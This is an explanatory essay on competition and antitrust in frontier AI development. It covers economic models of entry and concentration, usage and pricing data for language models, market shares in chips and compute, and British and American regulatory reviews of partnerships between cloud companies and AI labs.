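# Market concentration, antitrust and corporate power in frontier AI development

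## What economic theory predicts about competition in frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. The companies that train them, called frontier labs, include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and only a few supply the chips and cloud computing required. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) describes the market as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it, but also finds that better models keep appearing, which puts continued pressure on the leaders.

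Whether that pressure will last matters to competition authorities, which can use antitrust law, also called competition law, against monopolisation, anticompetitive mergers and agreements between rivals to limit competition. It also matters beyond the law, because companies that supply AI to much of the economy might gain political as well as commercial influence.

Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the level competition would bring. A firm keeps this power only while some barrier to entry, a cost or obstacle that a newcomer must overcome, holds off rivals. Economies of scale, where cost per unit falls as output grows, often form such a barrier because a small newcomer pays more per unit than a large incumbent. Economies of scope are the savings from using one product for many different tasks. When fixed costs are very large relative to demand, one firm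 can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could, and the market is a natural monopoly. Water supply is the usual example, because a second network of pipes would double the cost without delivering more water.

### Costs and barriers to entry

The economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra have applied these concepts to AI in most detail, and their conclusions have changed with the market. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found a tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier. A year later, sixteen labs had overtaken the original GPT-4, which had led the field. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described fierce competition and forces that may concentrate the market later. The abstract of the journal version (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) again lists natural monopolies as a possible outcome.

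Korinek and Vipra start from three kinds of cost. The largest is pre-training, in which a lab fits a model to vast amounts of text and other data. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Fine-tuning adapts the finished model to a particular use, such as work with a hospital's treatment records. It costs far less, but the expense recurs in each new field. Inference, or running the model, costs little per use. In November 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from GPT-4o, which they thought was close to its cost.

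If two labs spend the same amount on pre-training, it costs the lab with ten million users a tenth as much per user as the lab with one million. Labs also benefit from economies of scope, since the same model can edit prose, plan holidays and find errors in code.

Running costs have become more significant since then. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, the notes on a talk Korinek gave in November 2024, already mentions that models give better answers when they use more compute on each one. The OECD adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task. A big lab gains less from its size when a larger share of its total cost arises with each use.

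Three scarce inputs make it hard for new firms to enter. The first is compute. Labs have increased the compute used to train frontier models about fourfold a year for fifteen years. Spending on it has grown more slowly, roughly tripling each year, because chips became cheaper. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute, let labs estimate how much performance they will gain from this spending. Markus' Academy reports an extrapolation of the trend in which a model costs $10 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030.

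High-quality public text for training models is running out, and many websites now block the programs that collect it. This favours companies that own large stores of emails, videos or posts. Companies with the most compute also attract talent, because researchers want to work where they can train the largest models. A newcomer has to pay them a premium to leave.

Competitors can get around all of these barriers to some extent. Labs can substitute compute for data by generating synthetic training data, and researchers who change employers take a good deal of know-how with them.

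A Google engineer argued in an internal memo that leaks left Google and OpenAI with no lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, stating that they disagreed with it, and Fortune (2023) named the engineer as Luke Sernau. Sernau pointed to what happened after the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. Volunteers used low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small set of changes to a model while leaving most of it unchanged, to produce tuned versions in under a day for about $100. In one comparison, users preferred such a version to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau also wrote that Google could not hope to keep its methods secret while its researchers kept leaving for other companies.

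The $100, however, covered only fine-tuning; Meta had paid for the pre-training. Sernau did mention one group that had trained models from scratch, but it used the design of GPT-3, which was already some years old. Vipra and Korinek replied that the barriers are real for the most advanced models, but they also expected intense competition behind the frontier, so the two sides are closer than the memo's title suggests. Their disagreement is about demand. If most customers are content with a model somewhat behind the best, high barriers at the frontier protect rather little revenue.

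### How many labs the market can hold

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with digital platforms such as search engines and social networks. Those markets also began with a rush of entrants and years of losses. They then tipped, as advantages that grow with size left one or a few dominant firms, which began to earn monopoly profits. Economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from data, and user inertia drove this process.

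Scale is the strongest of the four in AI. As the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. The textbook model below illustrates the size of this effect, using figures that do not come from Korinek and Vipra.

In Cournot competition, n identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses its output while taking the others' output as given. If demand is unit-elastic, buyers spend a fixed sum S per year whatever the price. If each unit costs c to produce, the price settles at c × n/(n − 1), so a fraction 1/n of the price is profit before fixed costs. Each firm takes in S/n, so it earns S/n² before fixed costs. Firms keep entering until those earnings no longer cover the fixed cost F, which happens at about √(S/F) firms. Duvall and Ford (2001) derive this result for telecommunications in *Changing Industry Structure*.

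If buyers spend $90 billion a year and each lab needs $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, three labs earn $10 billion each, just enough to cover that fixed cost. A fourth would reduce each lab's earnings to $5.6 billion, so it stays out. If the fixed cost alone quadruples to $40 billion, two labs would earn only $22.5 billion each, so only one can survive. If spending quadruples as well, the market again supports three. If spending quadruples while the fixed cost stays at $10 billion, the number of labs only doubles, to six, because each additional lab also drives down the price.

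Competition could easily be harsher than this. John Sutton's theory of entry costs and price competition, set out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), implies, counterintuitively, that a market supports fewer firms when price competition is fiercer. Duvall and Ford, who follow Sutton, multiply earnings by a factor that equals one under Cournot competition and falls towards zero as competition intensifies. If the factor is one half, the $90 billion market supports two labs instead of three. If it is zero, firms undercut each other until price equals running cost, so a second lab could never recover its fixed cost, and only one lab enters and charges the monopoly price.

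Price wars today therefore do not rule out concentration later. The OECD calculates that quality-adjusted prices of language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Part of that fall reflects cheaper computation, and low prices threaten a lab's survival only if they squeeze its margin over running costs. Labs whose models have different strengths can also avoid the harshest price competition. But the general pattern holds beyond the Cournot formula. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) surveys a wide range of models and finds that the sustainable number of firms depends on scale economies, market size and the toughness of price competition.

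The example's more serious weakness is that it treats F as given. Although technology determines the minimum cost of a factory, a frontier lab chooses how much to spend on training, and it spends more to have a better model than its rivals. In *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, Ford and Stern (2011) explain that when firms choose their own entry costs in this way, market growth beyond a certain size leads them to spend more to compete on quality, and the number of firms can fall. Growth in AI revenue, which would otherwise make room for more labs, may therefore raise the cost of competing at the frontier.

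This does not necessarily hurt buyers. In Ford and Stern's simulation, quality rose faster than price, so buyers got more for their money even as firms dropped out. That measure covers only what a customer gets per dollar, so it would miss other kinds of harm. Research on AI itself has not yet filled this gap. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) works out how a profit-seeking developer should train a language model, but assumes a monopolist and leaves competition to later work.

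### Users, data and habit

Network effects were a major reason platform markets tipped toward a few dominant firms. A social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, but a ChatGPT user gains little directly when someone else signs up. Korinek and Vipra therefore consider network effects much weaker in AI.

An indirect version remains in the data feedback loop, in which users generate data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra do not regard user data as the main source of quality gains. They cite Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, who showed that the loop can even favour the firm that is behind if the returns to additional data fall quickly enough.

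Whether a follower can catch up depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's data and both double their stock. If quality grows with the square root of the data, the leader pulls further ahead. If it grows with the logarithm, both gain the same amount and the gap stays the same. The follower catches up only if returns fall faster still, for instance because quality approaches a ceiling.

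In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) puts more weight on whether firms can buy data from each other. A summary of that survey (Gans, 2024/2026) explains that an incumbent could share its data at almost no cost, since one firm's use of a dataset does not use it up, but refuses because sharing would strengthen its rivals. Market power fades where firms can trade data, because newcomers can buy what they need to catch up, but otherwise it tends to persist.

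Some newer work is more pessimistic about competition. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) predicts that the industry will move towards natural monopoly, even without misconduct, once the ratio of the data loop's strength to the rate at which data lose their value passes a critical threshold. On this account, static public datasets favoured competition, while training on human feedback and synthetic data pushes the industry past the threshold. The point about synthetic data is open to doubt, since a newcomer with no users can generate such data if it can pay for the compute. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, attributes the advantage to control over how future data will be generated and who may use them. If that is right, forcing an incumbent to hand over an old dataset would achieve little.

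Korinek and Vipra propose countering data feedback loops with public training datasets, access rights for all market participants and, in some cases, compulsory sharing. They concede that sharing conflicts with privacy law. A regulator could instead forbid a company to carry data from one of its businesses into another. User inertia protects a dominant lab much as it protects a dominant platform. To counter it, they suggest common technical standards, so that business customers can switch models easily, and services that offer several labs' models for one fee. Economies of scale call for stronger intervention. In an earlier paper, Vipra and Korinek considered regulating the leading labs like public utilities, with rules on price and quality. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a plain-language version of the later paper, adds publicly funded compute.

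### The intelligence feedback loop

Labs use their own models for programming and research, so the lab with the best internal model should make the fastest progress on the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop, and it has no counterpart on older platforms. They cite Google's statement in 2024 that AI already produced more than a quarter of its new code. If further progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader could keep widening its lead until it dominates the market. In the extreme case, a model would improve itself without human input and set off what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

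Faster progress does not necessarily lengthen the leading lab's lead. In a hypothetical example, two labs follow the same growth path, one three months behind the other, and learn nothing from each other. The follower has the tools the leader had three months ago, so it advances exactly as fast as the leader did then. The lead therefore stays at three months, however much AI tools speed up research.

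The size of a three-month lead depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19 per cent ahead. Once the doubling time has shrunk to three months, the same lead makes the leader's model twice as capable as its rival's, and at a doubling time of one month, eight times as capable. More generally, if capability A grows at the proportional rate kA^b and b is zero, growth is exponential and the ratio between the two labs' capabilities stays constant. The ratio grows only if b is positive, which makes progress faster than exponential, and it shrinks if b is negative. The proviso about difficulty in Korinek and Vipra in effect requires b to be positive, which means that better tools must more than make up for harder problems.

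Real labs also depart from the assumption of a common path. Followers shorten the lead by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff or studying its products, although labs have published much less about their methods since ChatGPT appeared. The lead can lengthen if customers leave the follower for a visibly better model, because the follower then loses the revenue that would have paid for its next model and drops off the path altogether. The loop therefore threatens competition most when it works together with scale, and much less on its own.

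Korinek and Vipra's remedies for the loop all work by making imitation easier. They propose compulsory disclosure of research results and model designs, quick outside access to the leading labs' best tools, public research, and support for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. They add that releasing such models may become too dangerous as capabilities grow.

Openness can also be a strategic choice. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an incumbent that decides how much of its technology to share while a rival considers entry. When entry costs are moderate, the incumbent may limit sharing just enough to keep the rival out, then charge a monopoly fee. When entry is so expensive that nobody would attempt it, the incumbent can be fully open without attracting a rival. An open AI model therefore does not prove that the market is contested. Under some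 conditions in this economic model, a legal duty to be open also leaves society worse off.

### Vertical integration

Most frontier AI labs have close ties to the companies that supply their compute or distribute their products. Vertical integration joins firms at different stages of production through ownership or contract. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its own models and builds them into its office software. As Korinek and Vipra described it in 2024, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came with the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

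Such ties can benefit customers. If a cloud provider and a lab both have market power and each adds a margin, the customer pays both margins. A merged firm would set a lower price, because it would take into account the sales lost to the second margin. Integration also makes it safer to invest in specialised equipment, because a separate partner could demand better terms once the money is spent.

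The main danger is foreclosure, the cutting off of rivals from an input or from customers they need. An integrated cloud company could deny compute to a competing lab, and an integrated lab could cut off the companies that build applications on its model. A firm can also foreclose rivals without refusing them outright, by giving them worse service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) formally models a market in which one firm runs the inference infrastructure, sells access to rival applications and offers an application of its own. Each application's quality is a weighted average of the service it receives and the developer's own effort. If service has a weight of 70 per cent and the infrastructure owner lowers a rival's service from 1 to 0.8, the rival must raise its own effort by about 0.47 on the same scale to maintain its quality. A slower connection or a later update might do this kind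 of damage, and an outsider would find it hard to prove.

Market power among AI suppliers could affect people who never deal with a lab. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton treat AI as an input that firms buy at a price set by suppliers with market power. Firms that adopt it lower their costs and displace some of their workers, whose wages then fall, so the price of AI affects wages as well as consumer prices.

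Korinek and Vipra want authorities to counter these dangers by examining exclusive contracts and investments as closely as full mergers. They also want authorities to have stronger powers to stop a takeover in advance, because nobody can take back trade secrets once a merger has transferred them. They would also require labs to serve similar customers on similar terms, a duty borrowed from public utility law. OpenAI, for example, gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which gave them a head start over their competitors. The duty would also stop a lab from favouring its own applications over its customers'.

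### Costs against revenues

Nearly all of the theory's predictions depend on the ratio of S to F, but the theory does not predict how that ratio will change. If the fixed cost in the earlier three-lab example triples every year, in line with the past growth of spending on training compute, while revenue only doubles, the market holds two labs after one year and one after three. If instead revenue triples and the fixed cost doubles each year, it holds five labs after three years. Korinek and Vipra call it unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits will rise faster. They point out that training costs cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, but that AI might also make the economy grow faster.

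Investors finance frontier labs largely on the basis of expected revenue. As long as they do, the market can support more labs than current sales would, and a loss of confidence could reduce the number of labs even if the technology stayed the same.

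## What figures on models, chips and cloud computing show

Vipra and Korinek called the market significantly concentrated in their first draft, circulated in September 2023, when OpenAI led in both technology and sales. By November 2024, sixteen labs had surpassed the original GPT-4 and OpenAI's technical lead had almost disappeared. Korinek and Vipra ranked the labs using the LMSYS leaderboard, where users choose the better of two models' answers to the same request. Its ratings work like chess ratings. If two models are Δ points apart, the higher-rated one wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). They found only 54 points between OpenAI's model in first place and Anthropic's in fourth, so users would prefer OpenAI's answer about 57.7 per cent of the time. Elon Musk's lab xAI, founded in March 2023, reached the top three in only 17 months.

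Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that customer spending on generative AI was concentrated in a few companies at the end of 2023, with OpenAI receiving 39 per cent, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent.

### Concentration depends on the market

Competition authorities often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The three shares above give 39² + 30² + 7² = 2,470. The remaining 24 per cent of spending would add 576 if it all went to one firm, and less if several firms shared it. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies class a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

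Microsoft, however, was selling products built on OpenAI's GPT-4. If the two companies count as one seller with 69 per cent, the index comes to at least 4,810. Counting them separately makes sense for measuring competition on price and features, because a business choosing an office assistant could get the two to compete for its custom. Combining them makes more sense for measuring dependence on the underlying model, which would be the same either way. The spending shares also leave out Meta's Llama models, which brought in no revenue because anyone could download them. An index based on use would count Meta as a competitor.

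The choice of market matters just as much in newer data. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models through one interface. They measured usage in tokens and calculated the concentration index for each kind of task. It was between 3,000 and 5,000 in programming, health and marketing. In translation it approached 8,000, about the level of a market that two sellers split 89 to 11 per cent. The index for all tasks together was much lower, because different labs led in different fields. The economists warn that their categories may not be markets in the antitrust sense.

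### Leaders, entrants and prices

No company held the lead on OpenRouter for long in 2025. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at about half early in the year, Google's passed 40 per cent by mid-year, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a coding model in August. The ten most popular models in December accounted for around 60 per cent of usage, and none of them had been on the market in February.

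This turnover is more informative than the shares, since OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Programming makes up nearly half of its recent traffic, and it has no data on people who use ChatGPT directly. An earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), put OpenRouter's revenue at just over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on direct access to models grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of that year. OpenRouter therefore handled perhaps one or two per cent of that spending.

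In late 2026 the best models still come from a handful of companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on 3 December. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Newcomers have mostly offered open models instead. The number of model developers on OpenRouter roughly doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85, but the number offering closed models stayed at ten from April onwards. Some earlier entrants have dropped back. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid $650 million for a licence.

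The price of any given level of ability has fallen very fast. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. But buyers moved to better models, and the average price they paid per token hardly changed during 2025. The leading labs also did little to compete by cutting the prices of existing models. Weighted by usage, the chance that a seller changed a closed model's price in a given week was 0.9 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for open-weight models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price as the previous version.

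Such stable prices fit the theory, in which labs compete on quality and choose their own costs. Those costs are far larger than the usual training estimates, such as $130 million for Gemini Ultra, which generally cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments that led to it. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. OpenAI divided its compute that year about evenly between serving customers and research and development, so if both halves cost about the same, research and development, including training, cost more than $8 billion. A rival that wants to match OpenAI's research would need to spend a similar amount, although one that only wants to follow a few months behind may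 need much less.

### How buyers switch between models

If models were interchangeable, a better or cheaper one would take customers from all the others. Fradkin tested this with daily usage data for 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, examining how use of competing models changed when three new ones came out.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while usage of models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, quickly became popular without any visible loss to its competitors. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google offered a free version with usage limits at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its customers even though it cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 per cent on a coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent. Fradkin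 concludes that customers see real differences between models, which lets a lab charge more than its running costs even when it lacks the best model.

This design can miss competition for new users. Traffic on OpenRouter grew about fivefold over those three months, so a lab could lose many potential customers to a rival's new model without its own usage falling. The data show that existing users rarely left for another lab in the weeks after a release, but they are less informative about where new users would otherwise have gone.

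Microsoft's Azure customer records track individual firms, which OpenRouter's public data mostly do not. Demirer and colleagues used these records to show that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90 per cent of their traffic to a single model, which suggests they were trying out alternatives more than dividing work between suppliers. But Azure sold mainly OpenAI's closed models in those years, so many of the firms may have been choosing between models from the same lab.

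Demirer and colleagues also estimated how buyers respond to price. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, so they could compare sellers of an identical product from day to day. A 1 per cent higher price was associated with about 1.1 per cent fewer tokens. That is a surprisingly weak response, since in a textbook market everyone would buy from the cheapest host. Speed and reliability differ between hosts, and OpenRouter's own software often picks the host for the user, so the figure does not measure how readily customers would leave one lab for another. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter traffic, also finds that demand responds little to price overall, with hobbyists looking for bargains and businesses paying more for important tasks.

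Weak substitution reduces price competition, which leaves room for more labs, but it also gives each lab some power over its existing customers.

### Open-weight models and distillation

Open-weight models limit that power, because customers who find the leading labs too expensive can pay much less for a model that performs as well as the leading ones did a few months earlier. Raschka measured this lag for each major open-weight model by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released on 4 November 2026. The lag grows every day until the next open release, so by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight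 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar results from its own index. Open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The lag was longer in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months in October 2026.

Part of the reason followers stay so close may be distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Alpaca, an early example, was an open model trained on a closed model's answers. The follower pays for access to the leader's model instead of repeating the research behind it, so competitors benefit from some of the leader's fixed costs. Because distillation needs a leader to learn from, it can keep a lab a few months behind the frontier at low cost, but a lab that wants to move ahead has to pay for its own research. Figures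 on lags cannot separate the contribution of distillation from that of published methods, staff who change jobs or independent work.

In Demirer and colleagues' statistical comparison, open-weight models cost 87 per cent less than closed models with the same test scores. Yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens was only about a quarter in January 2025, rose to 45 per cent in August and fell back to a quarter by December. The discount also seems to be smaller among the most capable models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60 per cent of its price. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but it also reports that the top four models were all closed.

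Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and customers outside China use them. DeepSeek reached 20 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic at its peak in 2025, and the coding apps Cline and Roo Code used its models alongside Claude and Gemini. Microsoft hosts DeepSeek's models on Azure, so American firms can buy them from an American supplier. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese models can substitute for American ones in some work, although public token counts do not show how many buyers are American.

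### Chips and computing power

The labs buy their main input from a much more concentrated industry. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that in early 2024 Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for AI. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (August 2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts its share of AI accelerators, a broader group of chips, at about 90 per cent. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 60 per cent, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about 60 per cent.

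Much of the difference probably comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. These add to the world's computing power, but other companies could not buy them until recently. Nvidia's share alone contributes 8,100 points to the concentration index using the accelerator figure and 3,600 using the computing-power figure.

Nvidia's profits are a more direct sign of market power. Huxiu reports that its margin is 75 per cent, around 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's, and that a top chip sells for about $30,000. Such margins attract rivals. AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion, and Google and Amazon have begun selling their chips to others. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller suppliers were winning over customers even before Nvidia's chief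 executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in late 2026. Nvidia also depends on its four or five largest customers, which have provided about half of its data-centre revenue.

Most of the chips belong to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It puts Google's share at about a quarter, mostly in chips Google designed, and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. If the other four American companies had equal shares, the concentration index for ownership would be about 1,150, plus a little for the smaller owners, well below the 1,800 threshold. A lab that needs to rent compute has fewer options than these figures suggest, because owners keep much of their capacity for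 themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 convert each lab's compute into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Lab | Median estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
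| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is uncertain, and the conversion relies on the chips' specifications, which can differ from their actual performance. But no lab was far ahead of all the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than a quarter of the AI compute then in operation, so there are enough chips for more frontier labs if the chips' owners are willing to rent them out, though many of those owners compete with the labs. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, and SpaceX, which has its own lab, now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

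### Hidden leads, losses and untested abilities

Public rankings compare only models that customers can use. Raschka points out that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Open-weight developers also finish their models before they publish them, so the true gap between the two groups could be larger or smaller than the public one. The true gap matters most for the intelligence feedback loop, which runs on internal models.

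Low prices are also hard to interpret while investors cover losses. Korinek and Vipra note that in 2024 many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered running costs, and that there were some signs prices were below those costs. Such prices could reflect ordinary fierce competition, or an attempt to win customers now and charge them more later. Korinek and Vipra add that pricing below cost is hard to prove in a young industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand.

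Shares of tokens also hide differences in revenue. If two labs each supply half of all tokens, one at $3 per million and the other at 30 cents, the concentration index is 5,000 by usage but above 8,300 by revenue, because the more expensive lab takes 91 per cent of the revenue. Revenue is the better guide to which lab can pay for its next model.

Benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, and a customer's own work is more like a private test. Demirer and colleagues suggest that buyers may pass up the large discounts on open-weight models either because the scores miss abilities that matter to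 them or because they care about reputation, privacy and customer support. The first explanation would mean that the leading labs are further ahead than the scores imply, and the second that they have an advantage a rival cannot remove just by training a better model.

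## What regulators and courts have examined

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies that also invest in them and sell competing products. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have asked whether these ties give the cloud companies control over the labs. In September 2026, a case in an American court raised the concern that the leading labs might stop competing with each other if they agreed to slow down for safety.

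### Cloud companies and the labs they fund

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by early 2025. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes what Microsoft got in return. OpenAI had to buy all its compute from Microsoft and host its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own products. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can.

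Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, so its influence came mainly from supplying compute. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a joint project with a developer whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the project did not go ahead. But OpenAI later reached a deal with Apple, apparently without objection from Microsoft. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it, but in 2024 it gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage.

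Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the arrangement in January 2025. Microsoft kept exclusive rights over OpenAI's API, the service developers use to build on OpenAI's models. For new computing capacity, Microsoft now had only a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft also let OpenAI build capacity with others for research and training, which made possible Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle.

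British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, the practical ability to decide that policy, and a controlling interest. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that creates one of these or moves the buyer up a level, but it normally has only four months after a completed deal becomes public. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA saw no reason to investigate then, because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By 2023, the CMA could act only if Microsoft had moved up a level.

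It seemed possible that Microsoft controlled OpenAI in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft helped him return within days. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy, and closed the case for lack of jurisdiction. It added that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

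The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether the exclusive deal harmed competition. A partnership can escape review at first because the lab is too small to matter, and again years later because nothing has formally changed. This gap is a good argument for Korinek and Vipra's proposal that authorities examine such investments as closely as full mergers.

Anthropic's deals raised fewer problems. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the CMA found that Anthropic's British turnover was below the £70 million threshold and that the two companies together did not reach a 25 per cent share of any market. It left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, it found that Google did not have material influence. Google held non-voting shares, and its agreements to supply compute and distribute Anthropic's models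 were not exclusive. A lab with two cloud suppliers can also use one as leverage in negotiations with the other, which OpenAI could not do before 2025.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice, studied the same three partnerships. It ordered the five companies to hand over internal documents, and its staff published the findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The labs had promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. In a September 2023 contract, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, as much as Amazon had agreed to invest at that point. It also promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google's reported investment of $2.55 billion.

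This circular spending makes the investment cheaper for a cloud company than for anyone else. Suppose the provider spends 60 cents to supply each dollar's worth of computing. If a $4 billion investment comes back in full as cloud spending, the provider gives up only $2.4 billion in resources for its stake, while an outside investor would pay the whole $4 billion. The advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because the provider could have sold that capacity to another customer. Chips were scarce in 2023, and one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. Rivals can thus lose access to compute even if nobody intends to foreclose them.

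The FTC staff also found that cloud companies received confidential information about their partners' finances and technology. One company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another agreement in effect stopped a lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the model appeared on the partner's cloud. Changing supplier is also slow. OpenAI still seemed to be moving its software to Azure 17 months after signing with Microsoft.

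The staff took no position on whether any of this was illegal. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in an agency press release that such partnerships can lock labs in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who later succeeded her, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), he called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it. He had a point, because the staff had not gathered the information from competitors and customers needed to establish harm. Their account of the partnerships' terms is reliable, though, since they had read the contracts.

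ChatGPT subscribers alleged such harm in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. They claimed that Microsoft used the exclusivity clause to restrict OpenAI's output and keep ChatGPT expensive, and that its price per token was 100 to 200 times competitors' prices during a price war in February 2025. According to the news site PYMNTS, they sought compensation for overcharges since November 2022 and an order to stop Microsoft from reimposing the restrictions.

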